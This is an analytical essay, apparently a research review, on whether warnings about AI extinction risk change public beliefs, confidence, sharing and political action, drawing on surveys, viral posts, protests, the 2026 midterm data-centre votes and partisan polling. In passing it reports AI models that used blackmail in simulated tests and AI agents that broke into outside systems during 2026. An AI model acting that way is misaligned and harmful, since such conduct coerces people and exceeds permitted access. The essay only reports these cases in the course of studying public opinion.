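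The people who moved were mostly those who said they had known little about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The 20% in the bottom row is two of the ten experts. If experts were as likely to move up as down, there would be a one in four chance that both moved down, so the table doesn't show that the talk made experts less worried. It is a little more interesting that none of the ten moved up, but they rated their own expertise, and nobody checked it.

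Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm, unchangeable view). The share who were "very" or "completely" confident went from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among the 15 people who had known only a little.

The audience was unusual. Everyone had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Half the attendees didn't complete both surveys, and those who left early or ignored the second one may have been less impressed. The study had no comparison group, and demand effects may also have inflated the rise, though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

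The timing of one question could also have exaggerated the pattern in the table. The organisers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. People who found the talk full of striking new arguments might well have decided that they had known little, while those who were unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all before. The talk would then have influenced how people rated their prior knowledge, as well as what they believed.

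### Reading three articles about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the effects of describing AI in human-like language, including verbs such as "thinks" and "decides", which critics argue mislead the public about what AI is. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned most of them to read neutral articles about AI, written with or without such language. A smaller group read seven or eight pages of warnings, taken from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that used blackmail in simulations.

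The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, but the warnings changed them on at least some questions. The 97 people who read the warnings judged AI's effect on society more harshly than before and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues looked only at how this group changed, but they also published the averages for the four neutral groups, which allow a comparison. The figures below are changes on five-point scales, and the last column is the average across the roughly 700 people who read neutral articles.

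| Opinion | After the warnings | After neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The comparison strengthens the first two results, since readers of the warnings ended up about half a point more negative than they probably would have been after reading neutral articles. It matters most for safety testing, where the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The change of questions can't explain the fall, because readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets and their answers moved in the opposite direction.

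In the bottom row, agreement that humans could lose control fell even among people who had just read about that danger, because here too the questions had changed. People first considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later considered stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, which fewer agreed with. Agreement fell much less among those who had read the warnings. Even compared with people who read neutral articles about language models, the closest match in subject, the gap is about 0.2 points. Hou and colleagues class this result as inconclusive, but the warnings probably did make loss of control seem more likely.

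The paper also reports that the warnings led people to describe AI in more human terms. Before and after reading, participants wrote a few sentences about a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and an AI model counted the phrases that described AI as human-like. If the effect were real, it would suggest that warnings lead people to picture AI as a kind of person, which campaigners would regard as a misunderstanding.

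The evidence for a change on the writing task is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Hou and colleagues use Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The factor is 147,324 for AI's effect on society, 36.87 for safety testing and 2.671 for the writing task. Hou and colleagues call the last of these "strong evidence" in the main text, but in their appendix they treat anything between one-third and 3 as inconclusive and reserve "strong" for values above 10. A reader who initially thought a change was as likely as not would now put the chance at about 73%. Unless 2.671 is a misprint, the study does not settle whether there was a change on the writing task.

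Hou and colleagues quizzed participants, but only to screen out people who hadn't read the articles. After each article, participants answered three multiple-choice questions, such as what "goal drift" means or why Hinton was worried, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. Nearly everyone who read the warnings passed, but nobody took the quiz beforehand, so the results can't show what anyone learned. Participants could also remember a definition for a minute without being able to explain the argument.

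Lower trust in safety testing could mean that readers understand it better or worse. Testing does miss things, as the summer's break-ins showed, so readers who concluded that tests are fallible learned something true, but concluding that tests are worthless goes too far. A drop of a third of a point in average trust could include many readers who drew each conclusion.

### Distortion or ordinary learning?

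One suspicious reading of the Harvard results is that newcomers were impressed because they couldn't see the weak points in the argument. After an hour with a persuasive speaker, the people who knew least became the most alarmed and gained the most confidence, on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. Self-described experts had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, and none raised theirs.

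But normal learning would produce much the same pattern, just as a first lecture on geology changes students' minds more than it changes geologists'. As a crude model, suppose a person's estimate is the average of all the arguments she has heard. A newcomer has heard two arguments that together point to 50%, and the talk adds two more that point to 80%, so her new estimate is 65%. Someone who has already heard 18 arguments pointing to 50% moves only to 53% after the same talk. The newcomer also has reason to feel more confident, because she has now heard twice as many arguments.

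Kestin and Soares favour this second reading. People whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But an audience that had been misled would also feel more confident, so the correlation is consistent with both readings.

Confidence is still the right thing to measure. A sensible newcomer should raise or lower her estimate of the danger after hearing a good case for or against it, but she should not become sure after hearing mainly one side. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of an audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear an equally able sceptic. If both halves became much more confident, in opposite directions, at least one would be more confident than the evidence justified.

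At Harvard, the rise in confidence was too small to be alarming. The audience's average confidence ended at the middle of the scale, and 72% were still less than "very" confident. They had also heard objections, though from a moderator rather than an opponent. The 0.80-point gain among newcomers is more worrying, but there were only 15 of them. There is more reason to suspect distortion from the campaign messages most people see, which are much shorter and rarely include an objection.

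### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand something. In experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell, because they had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

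In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would work, and their confidence in their understanding fell too. Their opinions on the policies also became more moderate, but later researchers who repeated the experiment could not reproduce that result. Discovering that they can't explain a policy seems to reduce people's confidence more reliably than it changes their opinions.

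People are probably prone to this illusion about AI risk. The vocabulary is easy to pick up, and "misaligned superintelligence" can feel like an explanation to someone who couldn't say how a system comes to have the wrong aims or why its makers wouldn't switch it off. Sceptics are equally prone to it, since they can easily repeat "it only predicts the next word" without being able to explain what such a system can or can't do. Just sharing an article can make people feel better informed about its subject.

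Rozenblit and Keil's method would suit a public talk well. Before people rate their confidence for the second time, the organisers could ask them to write down, step by step, how an AI system with the wrong aims might take control and which step is most likely to fail. If their confidence did not fall after the exercise, it would look more like learning. The written answers would also show what people had understood, and collecting them would add perhaps five minutes to the event.

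## Does sharing a warning lead to political action?

Matt Shumer's essay warning about AI passed 55 million views in about a day in February 2026. The first post of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which also warned about AI, had 169 million views by 13 September. Sharing is about the smallest action a campaign can ask for, and organisers usually hope it will lead to larger ones. A widely shared warning can get politicians talking within days, but there is little sign that many of the people who share it go on to do anything harder. American voters did act against data centres in November, but mostly because of concerns more immediate than extinction.

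### Shumer's letter to friends and family

Shumer (2026), who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, wrote an essay for the people in his life who don't work in technology. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a version shortened for Fortune, he compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed the coming pandemic. He wrote that AI had already taken over the technical part of his job, and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and most other people who work at a screen would soon have the same experience.

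He told readers to pay $20 a month for a good chatbot, practise with it for an hour a day, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children about careers. He also asked them to share the essay with someone "who should be thinking about this". He didn't ask for a law, a petition or a protest, so readers could have followed all his advice without contacting a politician.

Critics first attacked Shumer's evidence. He had written that he could describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. But he gave no data to show that AI could write whole complex apps without errors, as Gary Marcus complained to Kahn (2026) in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. Marcus added that Shumer cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete but did not mention METR's two standards, success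 half the time and 80% of the time, neither of which many businesses would accept.

Later events supported Shumer's view of the direction of progress more than his view of reliability. Within months METR's record for task length had nearly reached the level the median expert had expected for the end of the year. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin (2026) described in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* as much more capable than earlier models but harder to monitor. Coding agents were clearly improving fast, but the break-ins that summer showed what can happen when agents work unattended, a danger Shumer left out of his cheerful account of walking away from the computer.

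Shumer's forecast for other professions is harder to judge, partly because it exists in two versions. In the original, which Kahn quotes, he wrote that people building AI expected other workers to share his experience in one to five years, and that some expected it sooner. He thought "less" was more likely, which gives a deadline of about February 2027. In the Fortune version, he predicted only "more disruption, and soon", which is too vague to test.

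Kahn expects AI to transform office work by 2029, but thinks coding is a poor guide to how fast other work will change, because running a program can show that it has failed and there is no such test for a legal brief or a treatment plan. He cites an OpenAI test in which AI matched professionals on many tasks, but human experts agreed with one another about the results only 71% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them only 66% of the time. He infers that an automatic check could be wrong about a third of the time. That goes too far, since two experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better without either report being faulty. This objection doesn't undermine his broader point that companies can't easily automate work they can't easily check.

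Nine months after the essay, most of the public argument was still about jobs that AI might take. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Adam Mills, 2026) describes a Newsweek event after the midterm elections where a campaign adviser recalled young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had only just begun. Anxiety about the future is weak evidence about employment in either direction, but it does suggest that not all the professions Shumer listed had yet gone through what he described.

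Shumer also had something to gain from attention, since he invited readers to follow him on X for advice on the best models. Marcus pointed out that Shumer had previously exaggerated the abilities of a model he had trained himself. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) objected to the essay's tone. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone, and they replied that an essay that opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to scare people. Both work with the Abundance Institute and want fewer limits on AI. They worried that such fear was pushing legislators to restrict AI, but they named no law or legislator that the essay had influenced.

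### Coxon's resignation thread

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. In seven short posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require as large a sacrifice as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

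Other people had already resigned with a similar message. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Both were better qualified than Coxon to speak about safety, since Leike had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work and Sharma worked on safeguards. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had joined Anthropic only that July.

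The reaction of Coxon's colleagues was new. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog, paddo (2026) argues that these replies turned one man's accusation into a disclosure. Five days after Coxon's thread, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

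The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, which happens when people who have hidden an opinion discover that others share it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the logic in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten researchers are all privately afraid of what they are building. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. One resignation then leads the other nine to speak. But if the second researcher needs two people to go first instead of one, nobody follows the first speaker, even though the group is almost identical. This could explain why similar resignations had such different effects.

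The belief was fairly public, though. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. It was probably more unusual for employees to side publicly with someone who had just accused their employer of recklessness.

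Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim partly by how often they hear it, so repetition makes it seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat it. This differs from a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought. Coxon's colleagues may have been saying what they already believed, while much of his audience was forming a new belief. An availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

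The timing also helped. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the Hugging Face break-in and worries about jobs and data centres had prepared people to listen. All these explanations came after the fact, and luck may have mattered as much as any of them. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts put the same unknown songs on several copies of a music website. When visitors could see what others had downloaded, a song could be a hit on one copy and do poorly on another. Coxon's thread was posted only once, in September 2026, so there is no way to measure how often it would have been a hit under the same conditions.

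### Views, likes and reposts

By the morning of 13 September, according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. That is one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030.

Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts from roughly 1 million views, or one per 200 views. That is about five times the rate for Coxon's post, although the counts cover different lengths of time. Repost rates usually fall as a post spreads beyond people who follow its author or care about the subject. Coxon's larger total therefore doesn't mean that his words moved each viewer more than Sharma's did.

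The number of views is also higher than the number of people who saw the post. X adds a view when it displays a post on someone's screen, and counts the same person again if she sees it later or on another device. It doesn't measure whether she read it. If the average account saw Coxon's post three times, 169 million views would come from about 56 million accounts, some of them automated. Lichtenberg treats views as accounts when he writes of "over 100 million accounts" responding to the thread.

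The count also covers only the first of the seven posts. Coxon's requests came in the last one, where he urged researchers at AI companies to consider calling "for different conditions". He asked nothing of the general public. Forlini complained that the thread was more likely to create anxiety than change, because it offered no documents, no proposed law and no answer for a friend of hers who had asked what to do. Other people did urge readers to call their legislators.

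### What people pass on

Surprise helps a message spread. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. People were 70% more likely to repost false stories than true ones. False stories were also more novel and drew more surprised and disgusted replies, which may be why people shared them. Coxon's warning was old, but it was new for an Anthropic team leader to confirm it and give a number.

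Strong emotion also seems to make people more likely to share. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) found that New York Times readers were more likely to email articles that stirred awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more reposts.

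That second finding is less certain than its fame suggests. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) applied the same analysis to other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also showed that a deliberately absurd measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet, could appear to predict reposting. The phrase "Gambling with our lives" is moral and emotional, but nobody can say how many of Coxon's reposts it caused.

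A campaign that judges messages by how often people share them will tend to choose surprising and alarming ones. The best test of whether such messages also lead people to make an effort comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. One intervention was a gloomy account of the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants said whether they would share a climate message on social media. They could also screen pages of numbers, a tedious task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

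The gloomy account raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

This is good evidence that the same message can affect sharing and effort differently. It is weaker evidence against gloomy messages in particular, because cheerful messages didn't get people to plant trees either. Participants who had just worked through an intervention may also have had less patience for screening numbers. Doing that task alone at a computer is also not much like political action such as joining a march with friends.

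### Does a small act lead to a larger one?

Someone who shares a warning may come to see herself as a person who cares about AI risk and do more, or she may feel that she has done her part and stop. Researchers call a gesture for a cause that takes little effort "token support", and they have found examples of both outcomes.

In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kristofferson, White and Peloza found that people did more for a cause after a private token gesture than after a public one. In one experiment, people accepted a Remembrance Day poppy either to wear or to keep out of sight. A public gesture may satisfy people's wish to look good, whereas a private one reminds them of their values. Reposting a warning on X is very public, so the finding suggests it is less likely than a private gesture to lead to further action such as writing to a politician, which is mostly private.

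In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, Lee and Hsieh (2013) found a more encouraging result. People who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards. But they had chosen to sign, and some probably cared more to begin with.

Participation in large movements can fall steeply after the first click. In *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich examined records of 1.2 million people who had joined a Facebook group against the killing in Darfur. The vast majority gave no money through it and recruited nobody. But people who do little can still help those who do a lot. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (2015), Barberá and colleagues found that people on the edges of protest movements, who each posted only a little, together greatly extended the reach of the committed core.

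Sharing also affects the person who shares. Ward, Zheng and Broniarczyk (2023) found in *I Share, Therefore I Know?* that people felt they knew more about a subject after sharing an article on it, even when they hadn't read it. In one experiment, people who had shared an article about investing then took more risk with a simulated retirement fund. Someone who reposts a warning about AI could become surer of their views without learning anything, and then be less inclined to read further.

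### The example of Kony 2012

In March 2012, the charity Invisible Children released *Kony 2012*, a half-hour film that urged viewers to make Joseph Kony famous so that governments would arrest him. Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a militia that had abducted thousands of children in central Africa. The film reached 100 million views within six days, and a Pew survey that month found that 58% of American adults under 30 had heard about it.

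Viewers of Kony 2012 were supposed to share the film, contact celebrities and politicians, and cover their cities with posters on the night of 20 April. They shared it very widely, but the poster night drew small crowds in many cities. By then, critics had pointed out that the film simplified the conflict and that Kony had left Uganda years earlier. Six weeks had also passed since the film's release, which gave interest time to fade.

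Politicians did respond. Dozens of senators backed a resolution against Kony, and in April President Obama extended the mission of about 100 American military advisers helping to look for him. But Obama had sent those advisers in October 2011, months before the film, so the attention probably made an existing policy easier to continue. Kony was still free when the United States ended its part in the hunt in 2017.

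### Had extinction warnings mobilised anyone by 2025?

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass mobilisation. They cited online search data and the low rank that people give AI among society's problems. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

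Search data can support only part of this. People who see a warning on the evening news don't need to look it up, and those who look it up anyway may type "is AI dangerous" or a researcher's name. A term's line can also look low on a search chart because another term on the same chart was much more popular. But a movement big enough to worry politicians would probably have caused at least a small rise in searches for regulation. The chatbot story did cause one, which fits the view that people respond more to harms they can picture happening to their own family.

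The conclusion was reasonable in 2025. The following year was a much better test of it, with public break-ins by AI agents, the most widely seen warning so far, and a national election within four months.

### Letters, marches and bills

The thread prompted some people to write to Congress. On 10 September, a member of the public posted a letter on Resistbot, a service that sends messages to American politicians, citing Coxon and asking Congress to regulate AI. The letter, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, has 233 signers, about one for every 700 reposts of Coxon's first post. Another Resistbot letter, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, from 30 September, names two bills and has 135 signers. People could also telephone, write their own letters or use the tools of groups such as PauseAI. No public total exists, so these letters show that some people acted, but not whether thousands or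 millions did.

Turnout at protests in San Francisco did not jump after the thread. Hundreds of people had already marched on the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind there in July (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Nine days after Coxon's resignation, about two dozen people attended a rally in the city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, but its subject was getting a lot of publicity at the time. October's walkout also drew only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office.

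PauseAI's rally in November drew about a thousand people, a better sign of growth for a group that began with a handful of protesters in 2023. Jordan Mills reports that those at the rally demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI systems. The march with Extinction Rebellion two weeks later involved a wider range of people. It had giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front, and a representative of the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts, came to press for legal action. A thousand people is still a small protest compared with campaigns on other subjects, which have often drawn a hundred times as many.

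Politicians reacted much faster than street protesters. On 4 September Irwin found Congress largely occupied with other matters, and the Senate was away until the 14th. A week later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Within about two days of the thread, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Several of these politicians were responding directly to the thread, though it was not the only news that week.

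Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the main bill, a ban on superintelligence, by 4 September, before the thread appeared, so Coxon can at most have won it attention and support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the United States still had no federal AI law at the end of October. Seven weeks is very little time to pass one, particularly just before an election. As with *Kony 2012*, the clearest early effect was on what politicians said about a policy that some of them already supported.

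### AI in the November midterms

On 3 November, many American towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Lundry, who built a website to track these votes, counted 47 measures in ten states (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Others counted 40 wins out of 41, because they defined a data centre measure differently.

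Local opposition to data centres has mobilised people on a scale that no campaign about AI extinction risk has approached. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four plots of land that their council had set aside for data centres. The deal reportedly collapsed before the election, but about 80% still voted to overturn the council's decision.

Poll results on how much AI mattered in voters' choice of candidates depend heavily on the question asked. An election-day NBC poll suggests that it was a big issue. An earlier NBC poll, which Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses, and a poll by the Republican polling firm Cygnal suggest that it was not.

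| Source | What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lundry, on the NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major factor |
| Lundry, on the AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centres mattered to their vote | About 25% crucial |
| Lundry, on a TrueDot.ai survey | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
| Reason, on the NBC October poll | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
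| Adam Mills, on the Cygnal poll | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

An experiment in the TrueDot.ai survey helps explain the spread. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said the issue had influenced their vote. The margin of error on the 24-point gap is about 4 points. OpenAI paid for the survey and would prefer the lower number, but its sponsorship can't explain the gap because it applied to both halves.

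Many voters will agree that data centres mattered if a pollster's question assumes they did, but very few rank them first. In the NBC exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors. Reason argues that 3% is still much more than the issue would have received in 2024, and that anger about data centres is partly anger about prices.

Even these low figures overstate concern about extinction. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried voters most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts researchers report asking 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. They highlight damage to the environment, mentioned by 28%, and to quality of life, mentioned by 15%.

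Unease about AI probably still affected how people saw data centres. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, told the Newsweek event that people in his focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford said that warnings from AI executives about jobs and other risks had added to the anxiety. If he is right, campaigners may have contributed to votes that the issue of AI risk would not have won on its own.

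People were more opposed to data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. In the local ballots, the side favouring restrictions averaged 81% when the question was whether residents wanted data centres, and 51% when it was about general planning rules and didn't mention them. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people act on what they can picture, though data centres weren't among the themes they tested.

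PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time, 2026) adds that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But Republicans were unpopular for many reasons that year, and Reason magazine notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre, but most of those opponents still voted Republican.

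Many voters opposed superintelligence itself, but they had no obvious way to vote on it. In the late-September survey that Mousicos reports, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would have little or no control over it. Wilmington residents could vote against a building down the road, but voters who feared human extinction had no such measure and would have had to choose a candidate on that basis while also thinking about prices, corruption and a war.

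## Who is believed, and when do warnings divide the public?

In 2023, YouGov found that American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, despite three years of warnings.

This matters most to campaigners who want an international limit on superintelligence. The US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so a treaty that only one party supports is unlikely to pass.

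### How a worry becomes a party marker

Few voters have time to work out for themselves whether engineers could lose control of an AI system, and it is much easier to notice what trusted politicians and broadcasters think. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on American attitudes to immigration, summarises research on these "elite cues", which builds on the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work. Cues tend to have more influence when an issue is complex and when people know little about it, and both are true of AI risk for most voters.

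Zaller's theory also predicts that people who follow politics closely will tend to move in the same direction as long as leading politicians agree. When politicians disagree, these people divide first, because they hear the most cues and know which come from their own side.

People also react against politicians they dislike. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson found that an endorsement from the other party's leader turned Americans against a policy, while an endorsement from their own party's leader did little to increase their support.

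American voters now have such cues about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing down AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the left, is sponsoring the bill to ban superintelligence. Someone who has never thought about the subject could pick a side based on either name. But cues from the right conflict, since Steve Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

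The timing is consistent with people following cues, but also with other explanations. People may worry more about any danger when they distrust the government that has to deal with it, and the presidency has passed from a Democrat to a Republican since 2023. YouGov's comparison has only two dates, so it can't show whether liberal concern rose when Trump returned to office, when AI agents broke into outside systems or after the September warnings.

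### Where the parties agree

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in its survey and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a much wider gap in the AP-NORC poll. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about any technology, not only AI. The table adds figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and YouGov's September poll. All the figures are from 2026.

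| Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI poses at least some risk to society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| YouGov, February–March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
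| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

In polls, large majorities in both parties see some risk from AI. They differ most on how serious the risk is, how fast companies should develop AI and whether the government should do more. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation in general, which probably explains part of the gap on regulating AI. In its focus groups, Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation".

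The parties also differ over what they would give up for safety. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but Republicans cared more about competing with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes the same pattern in Politico's September poll, where Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead. A Republican can therefore fear losing control of AI but still oppose a pause because China might not pause too.

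Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. That objection applies much less to a treaty, and Engagious found that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. There were few of them, but the result suggests that conservatives may be more willing to support a treaty than an American pause, although a treaty would be harder to achieve.

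Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. If opinion on AI were already divided along party lines, most of them would probably have chosen their own party.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was not widening in the first half of 2026. In Annenberg's panel, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose between the spring and the summer from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The second wave ended in July, so these figures can't show whether Trump's opposition to a slowdown widened the gap in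 September.

Age may divide Americans on AI risk as much as party does, but polls differ on which age group is more concerned. The AI Policy Institute found its widest demographic split by age, with concern rising from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than older people. The polls used different questions, and the institute surveyed voters rather than all adults, so neither result is enough to conclude that older or younger people worry more about AI risk.

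### Arguments without party labels

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024, before either American party had put much emphasis on AI. The researchers randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

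The statements brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic one had more influence on people who started out hopeful, and the optimistic one on people who started out gloomy. Participants could also support one of three real petitions, and reading a statement reduced support for the two more extreme ones. About 3% of the sample actually signed a petition, and just over half of the signers chose the balanced one.

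Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI may not follow the usual path from economic shock to political polarisation. However, they invented the statements used in their experiment so that nobody would mistake them for a real politician's speech, which removed the cues that Zaller and Nicholson describe. The experiment shows that people can consider arguments about AI without polarising when no party is attached to them, but it didn't test what happens when the same words come from Trump or Sanders. The statements were also about jobs rather than extinction, and the parties still largely agree on jobs.

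In Britain, *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found that protective views on AI were broadly consistent across demographic groups. When the survey asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including child safety and copyright, they chose safety every time. None of the six was human extinction, and demographic groups can agree even when supporters of different parties don't, so these findings don't show whether Britain has a partisan gap like the American one.

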